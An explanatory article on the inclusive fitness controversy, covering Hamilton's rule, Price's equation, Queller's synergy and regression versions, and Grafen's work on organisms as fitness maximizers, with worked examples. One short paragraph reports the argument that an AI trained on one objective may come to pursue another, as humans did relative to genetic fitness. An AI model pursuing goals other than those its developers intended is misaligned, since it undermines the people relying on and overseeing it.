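# The inclusive fitness controversy and what organisms are designed to maximize

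## The puzzle of sterile workers and the question of what organisms are for

Inclusive fitness measures an organism's genetic success by its effects on both its own reproduction and that of its relatives. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in 1964 to explain why animals sometimes help others even when this reduces their own reproduction, and it became the standard framework for studying social behaviour. Many biologists also hold the stronger view that natural selection makes organisms appear designed to maximize their inclusive fitness.

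In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson, all then at Harvard, attacked the framework in the journal *Nature*, and more than a hundred biologists replied in its defence. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) saw little sign of reconciliation after several rounds of debate, even though both sides accept that selection among relatives happens. On Birch's reading, they disagree about whether the concepts Hamilton built to describe it explain anything. The argument continues. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, a reply to papers in which Fromhage and colleagues call inclusive fitness problematic, defends the claim about design as an "incredibly useful approximation".

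Different versions of a gene are called alleles, and population geneticists treat natural selection as a change in how common they are. Suppose 10 animals in a population of 100 carry some allele, and offspring always take after their parents. If the carriers leave 2.2 surviving offspring each on average and the rest leave 2, the next generation has 22 carriers out of 202, so the share of carriers rises from 10 per cent to just under 11. Chance and mutation also shift these percentages, but selection is the part of the change that comes from differences in reproduction.

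An organism's personal fitness is the number of its own offspring that survive, including any that survive only because others helped. A bird that raises four chicks has a personal fitness of four, even if one of them lived only because a neighbour fed it.

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that this definition doesn't depend on intentions, so insects can be altruists. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and vervet monkeys give alarm calls that warn others but draw the predator's attention to the caller. Such behaviour is puzzling because a vervet that keeps quiet still hears the others' warnings and runs less risk, so it should leave more offspring than the callers, and calling should die out.

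For a long time, many naturalists thought that monkeys call because it is good for the group or the species. G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith ended most of this thinking in the 1960s. A group of callers may well outlast a silent group, but a silent mutant among the callers will outbreed them, and monkeys breed much faster than groups split and die off.

### Darwin's difficulty with the ants

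The extreme case of altruism is an animal that never breeds. In ants, termites, and some bees and wasps, most members of a colony spend their lives foraging, building and tending a queen's larvae. Biologists call it eusociality when some individuals give up reproduction to raise the offspring of others. Naked mole rats are also eusocial. A sterile worker's personal fitness is zero. If selection works through differences in numbers of offspring, it is odd that sterile workers exist, and odder that they are so well equipped for their job.

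Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that sterile insects at first seemed "actually fatal" to his theory, but the text of the six editions at Darwin Online shows that he was mainly worried about how the workers' bodies had evolved. Worker ants have no wings, sometimes no eyes, and a differently formed thorax. Selection was supposed to build such features by small inherited steps, but sterile ants leave no offspring to inherit them. In several species the workers even come in two or three distinct castes that do not grade into one another. Darwin treated sterility itself as a preliminary matter. He saw no very great difficulty in selection producing it if a community profited from having some members that could work but not breed. Many modern accounts, including Scientific American's *The Elusive Calculus of Insect Altruism*, instead present the insects' altruism as the "one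 special difficulty" he confessed to.

Darwin's answer was that selection can act on a family. When a well-flavoured vegetable is cooked, the gardener can sow seed from its relatives and expect the same flavour. A breeder who likes the marbling of a slaughtered animal can breed from its relatives. Darwin thought that one could even breed oxen with very long horns, though oxen can't reproduce, by watching which bulls and cows produced the longest-horned ones. In 1866 he added an example he preferred, the garden flower called the stock. Some varieties always produce a large share of plants with double, sterile flowers, along with a few that have single, fertile flowers and carry on the line. The fertile plants correspond to the queen and males of an insect colony, and the sterile plants to its workers.

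In modern terms, the queen and workers can carry the same alleles, and the queen and males can pass on an allele even if its effects show only in workers. This account of how workers could come to differ from their parents holds up well.

Darwin was vaguer about how much a colony must gain before selection favors sterility, and about whom the worker's adaptations are for. His wording changed between the passages at Darwin Online: in 1859 he wrote that selection may apply to the family "as well as to the individual", but in a sentence added in 1872 he wrote that in social insects it applies to the family "and not to the individual". Throughout, he treated the community as the beneficiary. Hamilton supplied the missing calculation in 1964 with a rule that weighs a helper's loss of fitness against its relatives' gain.

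Ants, bees and wasps also have an unusual way of determining sex, called haplodiploidy, which comes up often in the later arguments. Unfertilized eggs develop into males, which have a single set of chromosomes, all from their mother. Fertilized eggs develop into females, which have the usual two sets. Because a male has only one set to pass on, all his daughters inherit the same chromosomes from him, which makes full sisters more alike genetically than they are in most animals. Hamilton saw this as a reason for a female to raise sisters instead of daughters. But termites are eusocial without haplodiploidy, so it may contribute to eusociality but isn't required for it.

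### Which traits spread, and what organisms look designed to do

When Darwin wrote of selection working on the family for a "serviceable end", he conflated two questions. The first is when a social trait becomes more common in a population, and the answer is a condition on births, deaths and who meets whom. The second is what, if anything, the resulting organisms look designed to maximize, a quantity biologists sometimes call a maximand. Someone who watches a bird at a nest and asks what all the feeding is for is asking about a maximand, and may know nothing about the alleles involved.

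Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, find in Hamilton's original work both a criterion for when an allele will spread and a goal that an individual's behaviour will appear to aim at. They add that theorists have often pursued only the criterion.

Talk of goals and design makes some readers reasonably nervous, but nobody in this debate thinks that ants have fitness in mind. Design doesn't have to mean perfection either. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) borrows the theologian William Paley's observation that even a broken watch is recognizably a device for telling the time. Gardner argues for keeping the idea of design on practical grounds. A biologist who knows what an organism is designed to do can work out the best design, compare it with the real organism, and learn from the mismatch.

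A complete explanation of how an allele spreads can leave the question of design open, as sickle-cell disease shows. In places with malaria, a person with one copy of the sickle-cell allele has some protection against it. A person with two copies has a serious blood disease, and a person with none has no protection. While the allele is rare, nearly everyone who has it has a single copy, so it spreads. As it becomes common, more children inherit two copies, and the spread stops at a frequency geneticists can calculate. But not everyone then has the genotype that would serve them best. When both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children will have two and another quarter will have none. Selection will not change the allele's frequency any further, but many people are still badly off by the standard that was supposed to be at a maximum.

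Birch uses this case in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* and describes a split between disciplines. Behavioural ecology textbooks teach that selection designs individuals to maximize their fitness, but most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify this claim. Birch thinks both sides have reason for discomfort, because the ecologists may be relying on a false assumption, and the geneticists have a harder time explaining why organisms are so well adapted if they drop all talk of maximizing.

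In social behaviour, even personal fitness, the obvious candidate for what organisms maximize, fails. Suppose an allele makes its carriers help whoever is nearby, and most of those nearby are relatives. Carriers will then tend to have neighbours who help them, so they may leave more offspring than the average animal, and the allele will spread. Yet each carrier would have left more offspring still by accepting help and giving none. Helping is correlated with high personal fitness in this population but does not cause it. Gardner concludes that selection need not make such animals look designed to maximize their personal fitness, and proposes inclusive fitness as the maximized quantity instead. Much of the controversy is about whether inclusive fitness can fill that role.

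The answer matters to some people who write about AI, because they treat "inclusive genetic fitness" as the objective on which evolution in effect trained humans. They point out that humans ended up pursuing other things, and warn that an AI system trained on one objective may likewise come to pursue another.

### Additivity, weak selection and frequency dependence

Whether inclusive fitness can be what organisms are designed to maximize depends a good deal on whether their effects on each other are assumed to be additive, meaning that the effect of one individual's act does not depend on what its partner does. Suppose that an animal that helps loses 1 offspring and its partner gains 2, whatever the partner does. The effects can then be added up separately, and if both animals help, each ends up 1 ahead. Now suppose that two helpers together can drive off a predator that neither could drive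 off alone. When both help, there is an extra gain, which biologists call synergy and Okasha and Martens write as *d*, and it belongs to neither animal in particular. This is a problem because Hamilton's measure credits offspring to the individual whose behaviour caused them, and there may be no fact about which helper should get the credit for offspring that took both to produce. Alarm calls can also break additivity, as Birch explains, because a monkey that has just given away its position may benefit less from the next monkey's warning.

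Weak selection is the assumption that the genetic variants being compared differ only slightly in their effects. It is attractive because it makes additivity approximately true even where additivity is strictly false. Suppose each monkey in a population calls with some probability, and a mutant's probability is higher by 0.01. The mutant's extra calling changes its own prospects and its neighbours' by amounts proportional to 0.01. The interaction, in which extra calling by one animal changes the value of extra calling by another, depends on 0.01 times 0.01, or 0.0001, which theorists consider small enough to ignore. Critics say this supports one doubtful assumption with another. Birch is more sympathetic, because Hamilton had separate reasons to believe that complex adaptations accumulate through many small changes. If they do, weak selection covers the cases that matter most for design,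 though not a mutation that turns a breeder into a sterile worker in a single step.

Frequency dependence means that an organism's fitness depends on how common the various types in the population are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two altruists who meet get 11 offspring each, two selfish organisms get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist none. If pairs form at random and half the population is altruistic, the selfish type averages 12.5 offspring and the altruists 5.5. The selfish type does better whatever the mixture, so it takes over. In a population that starts out almost entirely altruistic, selection alone therefore lowers average fitness from nearly 11 to 5. Results like this are a large part of why population geneticists gave up on the idea that selection maximizes fitness. Gardner replies that they refute only the idea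 that adaptation is for the good of the species. A selfish organism in the final population gets 5 offspring and would get none if it became altruistic, so it is doing as well as it can, given what the others do.

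## 1964 to 1982: Hamilton's rule and the definition of inclusive fitness

As a PhD student in London in the early 1960s, W. D. Hamilton worked out how much a relative has to gain before selection favours helping it. He wrote a long mathematical paper, and a reviewer, later revealed to be John Maynard Smith, asked him to split it in two. In the meantime Hamilton sent a short summary to *Nature*. According to Gardner's *Hamilton's Rule* (2015), the journal rejected it immediately and suggested he try a psychological or sociological one. The summary came out in *The American Naturalist* in 1963 and the long paper, in two parts, in 1964. Maynard Smith published his own treatment in *Nature* that year and called the process kin selection, which is still the usual name for selection that works through effects on relatives.

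Two older British geneticists had come close to Hamilton's idea. In 1930 R. A. Fisher suggested that insect larvae could evolve a nasty taste because a predator that has tried one will leave that larva's siblings alone. In 1955 J. B. S. Haldane discussed whether a gene could spread if it made people risk their lives to save a drowning child. Hamilton (1964) credits both in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* and adds that Haldane's argument seemed to cover only rare genes.

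In his 1963 summary, *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton imagined an allele G that makes its carriers altruistic. Each altruistic act removes some genes from the gene pool and adds others. G spreads if the net addition contains a higher proportion of G than the pool already does. Hamilton concluded that the relative's gain must be more than 1/r times the altruist's loss, where r is their relatedness. The gain must therefore be more than twice the loss for a full sibling and more than four times the loss for a half-sibling, so an animal acting on this principle would give its life to save three brothers but not to save one. If b is the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the altruist, the condition is rb > c, which Eric Charnov named Hamilton's rule in 1977.

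### Where rb > c comes from

Hamilton's proof handles animals with two copies of each gene and any number of relatives, but a simpler case gives the same rule. Suppose animals with one copy of each gene live in pairs of relatives, and a share p of the population carries an allele for helping. A carrier gives up c offspring so that its partner can have b more.

Two relatives have some probability r of having inherited their copies of this gene from the same recent ancestor. For full siblings, r is one half, because each inherited its copy from one of two parents, and half the time it was the same parent. Copies from the same ancestor are identical. Otherwise, the partner's copy is effectively a random draw from the population, and it is the helping allele with probability p.

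So a carrier's partner is also a carrier with probability r + (1 − r)p. A non-carrier's partner is a carrier with probability (1 − r)p, since a copy identical to its own would be a non-helping one. The difference between the two probabilities is r.

Now count offspring, starting from the number w that an animal would have if nobody helped anybody:

- carriers average w − c + b[r + (1 − r)p]
- non-carriers average w + b(1 − r)p

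The first line minus the second is rb − c. Carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers when this difference is positive, so the allele spreads when rb > c.

The result does not depend on the allele's frequency. Among full siblings with b = 3 and c = 1, if a tenth of the population are carriers, 55 per cent of carriers have a helpful partner, against 5 per cent of non-carriers. If nine tenths are carriers, the figures are 95 and 45 per cent. Everyone gets more help in the second population, but the gap is 50 points in both, so carriers average half an offspring more than non-carriers in both. Relatedness measures how much more likely a partner is to carry the actor's allele than a random member of the population is. Siblings can therefore have a relatedness of one half even though, as Gardner points out, humans share 99 per cent of their genes with chimpanzees. Genes that everybody has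 do not affect which allele spreads.

The rule also limits selfishness. By Hamilton's reckoning, an animal benefits from taking food from a full sibling only if it gains more than half as many offspring as the sibling loses.

In the second 1964 paper Hamilton looked for cases where the rule predicts something less obvious than kindness to siblings. An animal that has finished breeding has no more offspring to lose, so c is zero and even a faint relationship to its neighbours should be enough to make it altruistic. For a moth, whether that means dying soon or living on depends on the species. A bird that finds a camouflaged moth gets better at finding others, so an old camouflaged moth endangers its neighbours by staying alive. An old moth of a brightly coloured, foul-tasting species protects its neighbours, because a bird that tries it learns to avoid them. The zoologist A. D. Blest had just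 reported that, among some moths, the camouflaged species die sooner after breeding than the foul-tasting ones, and even seem to wear themselves out in random flight. Hamilton thought selection on such old animals must usually be weak, so the moths are only a suggestive case.

Hamilton acknowledged his model's limits. It assumes that animals breed once and that selection is slow. It doesn't apply to a new mutation, which an animal's siblings may not share. It also assumes that the size of an effect doesn't depend on the genotype of the animal that receives it. Critics later attacked this last assumption, known as additivity.

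### What Hamilton took away and what he added

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a helping allele spreads. To describe what the resulting animals appear designed to do, Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, defines a property of the individual called inclusive fitness. It is the individual's personal fitness without any of the harms or benefits due to its social environment, plus the effects, good and bad, that the individual has on its neighbours' reproduction. Each of those effects is multiplied by the individual's relatedness to the neighbour: one for a clone, one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a cousin, and zero for a stranger.

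The multiplication is there because helping a relative reproduce passes on one's own genes in diluted form. When an animal helps a full sibling to reproduce, half of the extra genes in the next generation are copies of the helper's own. The other half are, in effect, a random sample of the gene pool, which leaves its gene frequencies unchanged. Hamilton called this the diluting effect. It slows selection without changing its direction, so an allele that benefits its carriers' full siblings spreads half as fast as one that gives the same benefit to the carriers themselves.

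The stripping is harder to get used to, because it means an animal gets no credit for some of its own young. In Birch's example of a social insect colony, Hamilton's procedure credits larvae to the workers who rear them, not to the queen who laid the eggs.

Stripping is needed because every offspring should count only once. In some birds, a young adult stays at home for a while to help raise its siblings, and later breeds with the help of younger relatives. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* explains that the extra chicks raised with this later help already count towards the inclusive fitness of the younger helpers. If they also counted for the parent, as part of the reward for its own earlier help, helping would look more beneficial than it is.

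Theorists still disagree about how much of the effect of others' social behavior to subtract from an individual's number of offspring. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) subtract only the effects of social interactions in which animals differ genetically. No such effects are subtracted in the rival measure, folk inclusive fitness.

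Hamilton said that species following his model should evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". He proved a narrower result, that the average inclusive fitness in a population always rises if individuals only ever benefit their neighbours. If some of them do harm, selection still pushes the average upward in each generation but may overshoot and leave it lower than before. He also admitted that his equations dealt with averages for each genotype and not with the inclusive fitness of individuals, though he thought the individual version "nevertheless a useful one". But a theorem about averages does not establish that individuals are well designed, as the sickle-cell case showed.

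### Counting help received instead of help given

Hamilton started with a quantity he called neighbour-modulated fitness, and only then defined inclusive fitness. His first equation gives each individual a baseline of 1, then adds the effects of its own genotype and of its neighbours on its reproduction. The total amounts to personal fitness, because it removes none of these effects and does not count the individual's effects on others' reproduction.

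The two ways of counting give different totals but the same verdict. Take the full siblings again, with b = 3, c = 1, a tenth of the population carrying the allele, and a baseline of 2 offspring:

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-modulated fitness | 2 − 1 + (3 × 0.55) = 2.65 | 2 + (3 × 0.05) = 2.15 | 0.5 |
| Inclusive fitness | 2 − 1 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

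In the top row, carriers do well because their partners tend to help them, and in the bottom row, because they help partners who tend to share their genes. Both rows describe the same fact, since rb is both the extra help a carrier receives compared with a non-carrier and the value of the help a carrier gives.

The match depends on additivity, meaning that b must be the same regardless of who gives or receives it. If two helpers together produce an extra gain d, the top row still works if d is added for every carrier whose partner is also a carrier, although whether selection favours the allele may then change as it becomes more common. It is not obvious where to add d in the bottom row.

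Hamilton moved away from neighbour-modulated fitness, even though it works in more cases, partly because it was inconvenient. To calculate it he needed to know how likely each kind of neighbour was, which depends on the allele's frequency and the mating system, and he found the formulas "unwieldy". Levin and Grafen give another reason, which has more to do with design. An animal can't control which genes its neighbours carry, so it can't adjust its neighbour-modulated fitness in the way a designed thing adjusts towards a goal. It can control what it does to itself and to others, and inclusive fitness counts only those effects. This makes inclusive fitness a better candidate for a maximand than neighbour-modulated fitness, even though it predicts less well and can't be defined without an extra assumption.

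### Sisters in ants, bees and wasps

Hamilton's best-known application of his theory was to insects in which males develop from unfertilized eggs. If a female's mother mated only once, the chance that a full sister inherited the same copy of a randomly chosen allele depends on which parent it came from. Half the time it came from their father, who had only one set of chromosomes, so her sister certainly has it too. The other half of the time it came from their mother, and her sister has an even chance of having it. The overall probability is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or ¾.

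Her own daughter gets half of her alleles, so their relatedness is the usual ½. Her brother has no father, so he can share only the alleles she got from their mother, which gives a relatedness of ½ × ½, or ¼.

So a female who can raise either a daughter or a sister with equal effort does better to raise the sister. Hamilton calculated that she should stay in her mother's nest until adding another sister becomes one and a half times as hard as starting her own family. This seemed to explain why worker colonies had evolved several times among these insects, and why the workers are female.

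But a colony has to produce males as well. By Hamilton's weights, a worker who helps to raise ten sisters and ten brothers gets 7.5 + 2.5 = 10. Raising ten daughters and ten sons of her own would give her 5 + 5 = 10. Her higher relatedness to sisters is exactly offset by her lower relatedness to brothers, so she gains no more from helping than a female termite would.

A worker could do better by raising mostly sisters. If every colony did this, though, males would become scarce and each would have several mates, so a female would then do better to leave and produce sons. Hamilton also pointed out that a worker should be willing to raise the queen's daughters but prefer her own sons (related to her by ½) to the queen's (¼). Workers in many species do lay male eggs. He warned against making too much of this, because a worker can lay male eggs without mating, which makes it the easiest way for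 her to be selfish.

Queens that mate with several males are a further problem. If two males father equal shares of the daughters, the average relatedness between sisters falls to ½, and if eight do, as one estimate for honeybees suggested, it falls to 5/16. By Hamilton's reasoning, worker behaviour should not originate in a family with more than two fathers. He suggested that once workers had become highly specialized, the advantages of colony life could sustain the system anyway. Fifty years later, Gardner concluded that haplodiploidy "appears to have been a red herring", though he still considers inclusive fitness central to explaining insect societies. Even at a relatedness of ½, workers can evolve if they add enough to the colony's output.

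### Price's equation and relatedness without family trees

Hamilton calculated relatedness from pedigrees in his 1964 papers, but he already suspected that ancestry wasn't essential. He imagined a cluster of genes that gave its carriers a visible feature and made them notice it in others and treat those others well. Carriers would then help each other whether or not they were related. Biologists later called this the green-beard effect.

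The mathematics to handle such cases came from George Price, an American working in London. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, describes selection of any kind with one short formula. Let z be a trait and w an individual's number of offspring. Then, if offspring resemble their parents on average,

change in average z = covariance of w and z ÷ average w

Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. Here it is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. In the previous section's population of 100 animals, z is 1 for the 10 carriers, who average 2.2 offspring, and 0 for the other 90, who average 2. The covariance is 0.018 and average fitness is 2.02, so the share of carriers should rise by 0.018/2.02, or about 0.009, which agrees with the direct count.

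The formula also applies outside genetics, and Price used it for students whose chance of passing a course varies with their IQ. The full version has a second term for cases in which offspring differ systematically from their parents, for example because of mutation. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967 had found the covariance part before Price, who didn't know of their work.

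Hamilton used the equation in a paper in *Nature* later in 1970. In modern notation, the argument starts with an animal whose own helping allele costs it c, and whose partner's allele, written z′, brings it b:

w = baseline − cz + bz′

Put this into Price's formula, and the allele increases when

b × (covariance of z and z′ ÷ variance of z) > c

The expression in brackets replaces r. It is the slope of the line that best predicts a partner's genotype from an individual's own. In the haploid pairs, the slope is a carrier's chance of having a carrier for a partner minus a non-carrier's chance. That difference equals r, so the rule is unchanged for ordinary relatives.

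The formula, however, no longer refers to ancestors. McGlothlin, Wolf and colleagues (2014) point out in *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* that r in this sense covers any non-random association between the genes of social partners, whether it comes from family ties, population structure or green beards. Theorists later treated b and c as slopes too, which led to the regression form of Hamilton's rule.

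Relatedness can now also be negative. Suppose a population has ten animals, five of them carriers. A carrier that meets one of the others at random has a 4/9 chance of meeting another carrier, while a non-carrier has a 5/9 chance of meeting one, so the slope is −1/9. An allele that made its carriers harm whomever they met could therefore spread if each act reduced the victim's fitness by more than nine times as much as it reduced the actor's. Biologists call such behaviour spite. In a large population the slope for random encounters is close to zero, so animals should rarely reduce their own fitness to harm strangers.

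### Counting the same offspring twice

By the 1970s inclusive fitness was in the textbooks, but its definition often left out Hamilton's step of removing the effects of the social environment from an animal's own offspring count. Students were taught to add all of an animal's own offspring to its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. E. O. Wilson, later a leading critic of the framework, gave a definition of this sort. In 1982 the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen showed that this definition can give the wrong direction of selection.

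*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* retells his example, in which an allele makes an animal give up c offspring so that its full siblings can have b more between them. If c is 1 and b is 1.5, helping should not spread under the rule, because half of 1.5 is 0.75, which is less than 1.

The textbook definition starts with the carrier's own offspring. The carrier loses 1 by helping, but its siblings are more likely than average to be helpers too, so it gains 0.75 more from others' help than a non-carrier does. The definition then adds the effect of the help it gives, 1.5 weighted by one half, which is another 0.75. The total is −1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = +0.5, so helping seems to be favoured. In general, this method favours helping whenever b > c, as if siblings were clones.

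The mistake is to include both the help given and the help received. This counts each extra offspring twice, once for the sibling that made it possible and once for the sibling that produced it. Counting offspring directly, without using inclusive fitness, shows which answer is right. If the allele is rare and everyone else has 2 offspring, carriers have 2 − 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the allele will disappear.

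A version of this mistake is still easy to make. *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* (Levin, Caro and colleagues, 2019) describes a dispute about whether nestlings should beg more greedily if their parents are likely to separate. Suppose that a chick that begs less leaves each parent able to raise one more chick next year. If the parents stay together, the chick gains two full siblings, worth 2 × ½ = 1. If they separate, it gains two half-siblings, worth 2 × ¼ = ½, so it has less reason to hold back. Bebbington and Kingma had argued that separation makes no difference, because the chick ends up with two broods of half-siblings instead of one brood of full siblings. On the most natural reading, they were counting every chick in both future broods, including those that the parents would have raised anyway. In a comparison of 60 bird species, begging was a less reliable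 sign of need where parents were more likely to separate or die.

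## 1985 to 2010: Making the rule general and turning it into a claim about design

Hamilton's model assumed that an act has the same effect whoever receives it. Ant queens that start a nest together break this assumption. If one of them dies before the first workers hatch, the other inherits her workers and has a double brood, which never happens to a queen that starts alone. According to Levin and Grafen, critics had pointed out since at least 1978 that such effects cause problems for Hamilton's rule. The American biologist David Queller repaired the rule twice. In 1985 he added a term to it, and in 1992 he kept its original form but redefined b and c.

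### A separate term for synergy

Suppose two animals meet, and each either helps or doesn't. Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, shows that three numbers can describe any such game: the cost c to a helper, the benefit b to its partner, and the extra effect d that each gets only when both help. A helper whose partner also helps gets −c + b + d, rather than the −c + b it would get if the effects were additive.

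For both the ant queens and warning colours, d is positive. A bright insect is easier for a bird to see, but a bird that has eaten one and found it foul will avoid other bright insects and may still eat dull ones. In the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of fights over a resource, d is negative because two aggressive animals that meet may injure each other, so aggression is most advantageous when it is rare.

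In *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* (1985), a two-page article in *Nature*, Queller left b and c alone and corrected the rule with what he called coefficients of synergism. Such a coefficient does for d what relatedness does for b. It measures how much likelier a carrier of the helping allele is than a non-carrier to be in a pair where both help. For the pairs of relatives in the previous section, this is easy to work out. A non-carrier is never in such a pair. A carrier is in one whenever its partner is also a carrier, which has probability r + (1 − r)p, where p is the share of carriers in the population. So helping spreads when

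−c + rb + d[r + (1 − r)p] > 0

Matthijs van Veelen, in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, calls this Queller's rule.

Take full siblings with c = 1 and b = 1.5, the numbers from the example of double counting. Without synergy, helping cannot spread, because half of 1.5 is only 0.75. Now suppose that when both siblings help, each gains an extra 0.4. The condition becomes

−1 + 0.75 + 0.4(0.5 + 0.5p) > 0

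which is true when p is above 0.25. While helpers are very rare, about half of them have a partner who helps, so the bonus is worth 0.2 on average and they are still 0.05 behind. When nearly everyone helps, the bonus is worth 0.4 and helpers are 0.15 ahead. Selection therefore removes the allele if less than a quarter of the population carries it, and spreads it to everyone if more than a quarter does. A new mutation of this kind would disappear unless chance carried it past a quarter. Hamilton's original rule cannot give a result like this, because p does not appear in it.

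Queller's 1985 model also covers reciprocity, by replacing r with a measure of how well an animal's genes predict its partner's behaviour, compared with how well they predict its own. If animals tend to return the help they get, this measure can be high even between unrelated animals.

### Costs and benefits as slopes

Hamilton had already used Price's equation to redefine relatedness as the slope of a line. In *A general model for kin selection* (1992), Queller treated the cost and benefit as slopes too.

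Imagine 2,000 animals in pairs of full siblings, with the same costs and benefits as before and a baseline of 2 offspring each. A tenth of the animals are helpers.

| | Animals | Actual offspring | Offspring by the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper, partner helps | 110 | 2.9 | 2.79 |
| Helper, partner doesn't | 90 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Non-helper, partner helps | 90 | 3.5 | 3.64 |
| Non-helper, partner doesn't | 1,710 | 2 | 1.99 |

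The last column comes from the formula that fits the data best while allowing only two effects, one for helping and one for having a partner who helps. These effects are the new cost, about 0.85, and the new benefit, about 1.65. The formula has no term for a bonus that depends on both animals at once, so the fit spreads the bonus over the other two effects, which understates the cost of helping and overstates the benefit of being helped.

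The formula is slightly wrong about each of the four groups, but its errors cancel among helpers and among non-helpers. For example, it gives 110 of the helpers about 0.11 offspring too few and the other 90 about 0.14 too many. It therefore gets both averages right, 2.045 offspring for helpers and 2.075 for non-helpers. Half of 1.65 is less than 0.85, so the rule correctly predicts that helping declines.

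The errors cancel in this way whatever the data are, which is why the regression form of Hamilton's rule always holds. Let z be 1 for an animal that carries the allele and 0 for one that doesn't, let z′ be the same for its partner, and let e be the error of the formula. Then

w = constant − cz + bz′ + e

By Price's equation, the allele increases if w and z have a positive covariance. That covariance is the sum of three parts: −c times the variance of z, b times the covariance of z and z′, and the covariance of e and z. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, makes the third part zero. Dividing the rest by the variance of z leaves rb − c, so the allele spreads when rb > c. This result holds however an animal comes to have w offspring, even if there is synergy, but it requires that offspring resemble their parents on average.

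The price of this generality is that b and c now describe a whole population instead of an act.

| Share that help | Fitted benefit | Half the benefit | Fitted cost | Helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 | declines |
| 25% | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | stays level |
| 50% | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | spreads |

In all three populations, a helper gives up 1 offspring, its partner gains 1.5, and when two helpers meet, each gains an extra 0.4. The slopes change because helpers meet each other more often as they become common. The rule keeps its form, but its coefficients no longer come directly from the payoffs, as *Hamilton's rule in finite populations and synergistic interactions* (2016) points out.

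The guarantee also depends on predicting an animal's number of offspring from its genes. Biologists usually observe behaviour rather than genes, and in *Quantitative genetics, inclusive fitness, and group selection* (1992) Queller worked out when they can use behaviour instead. If they predict an animal's number of offspring only from whether it behaves altruistically, the effect of any help it receives from relatives ends up in the error. Altruists tend to have altruistic relatives, so the error is correlated with the genes for altruism and no longer drops out. Ignoring this would lead them to conclude that altruism can never evolve. Including the social partner's behaviour in the prediction solves the problem if the effects are additive.

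### Why defenders preferred the regression form

When defenders of Hamilton's rule called it general, they usually meant the regression form. Van Veelen lists Grafen, Gardner and Queller himself among those who insisted on a single equation for every case. One attraction of this form is that no game is a counterexample to rb > c when b and c are regression slopes, whereas a critic can easily invent one when they are payoffs. Queller's extra term handles the two-player game above, but more complicated interactions need further terms, and the rule soon stops being simple. With slopes, biologists could keep one short rule that separates effects on fitness from relatedness, and use it to compare models that otherwise have little in common.

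Field biologists had already estimated thousands of slopes to find out how traits such as size affect reproduction. McGlothlin and colleagues explain that adding the partner's traits to the same analysis gives estimates of Hamilton's cost and benefit, but by 2014 hardly anyone had done this for altruism in the wild.

The defenders knew that this generality comes partly from definitions. Gardner, West and Barton (2007) wrote that Price's equation in a sense "does not tell us anything that we did not already know", and valued it for dividing up evolutionary change usefully. Queller noted in 2011 that replacing the partner's genes in the formula with the phase of the moon would give an equally correct rule, so the choice of what to include needs a causal reason. For synergy he preferred his older approach, which gives synergy a separate term, because it shows that some helpers only lose c while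 others also get a bonus. Later critics went further and called the regression form empty.

Most theorists used neither of Queller's versions in their everyday work. Birch and Okasha (2015) report in *Kin Selection and Its Critics* that the most common version is an approximation for weak selection. It ignores synergy because synergy has a tiny effect when the variants differ only slightly. Birch and Okasha distinguish this approximation from the special version, in which b and c are payoffs, and from the general version, in which b and c are slopes. The special version is exact only when payoffs are additive.

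### The individual as a maximizing agent

Hamilton had also claimed that animals are designed to maximize their inclusive fitness. A rule about which alleles spread does not show this. His proof was about averages, and Grafen thought that few people had found the derivation convincing. In the late 1990s, Grafen began a project to justify the claim rigorously.

Darwin had argued that the mechanical processes of inheritance and unequal reproduction can produce the appearance of design. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen (1999) proposed to describe both the processes and the design mathematically, and then connect the two descriptions. Population genetics already described the processes. To describe design, he turned to economics and game theory, in which an agent picks the available option that gives it the most of some quantity. He called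 the comparison between an organism and such an agent the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy. Biologists already relied on this analogy when they described animals as selfish or in conflict, and Grafen thought it safer to make the analogy precise than to try to avoid such words.

The analogy does not require average fitness to rise. Hamilton had claimed both that selection increases inclusive fitness in the population and that individuals are designed to maximize it. Grafen pointed out that the second claim can hold without the first when fitness depends on how common each type is, and he pursued only the second.

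Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, began with animals that do not affect one another. One side of the link is a population with genes, behaviour and numbers of offspring, in which Price's equation gives the change in each allele's frequency. The other side is what economists call an optimization program: a single decision-taker, a set of possible strategies, and a quantity to maximize. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, extended the link to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity. Both papers prove four results, which in the social case are roughly these:

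- If every individual has the best available strategy, no allele is expected to change in frequency, and no mutant with another available strategy would spread.
- If all individuals do equally well but could do better, no allele is expected to change, but some mutant would spread.
- If some individuals do better than others, the expected change in each allele's frequency equals its covariance with how well individuals do.
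- If no allele is expected to change and no mutant would spread, every individual has the best available strategy.

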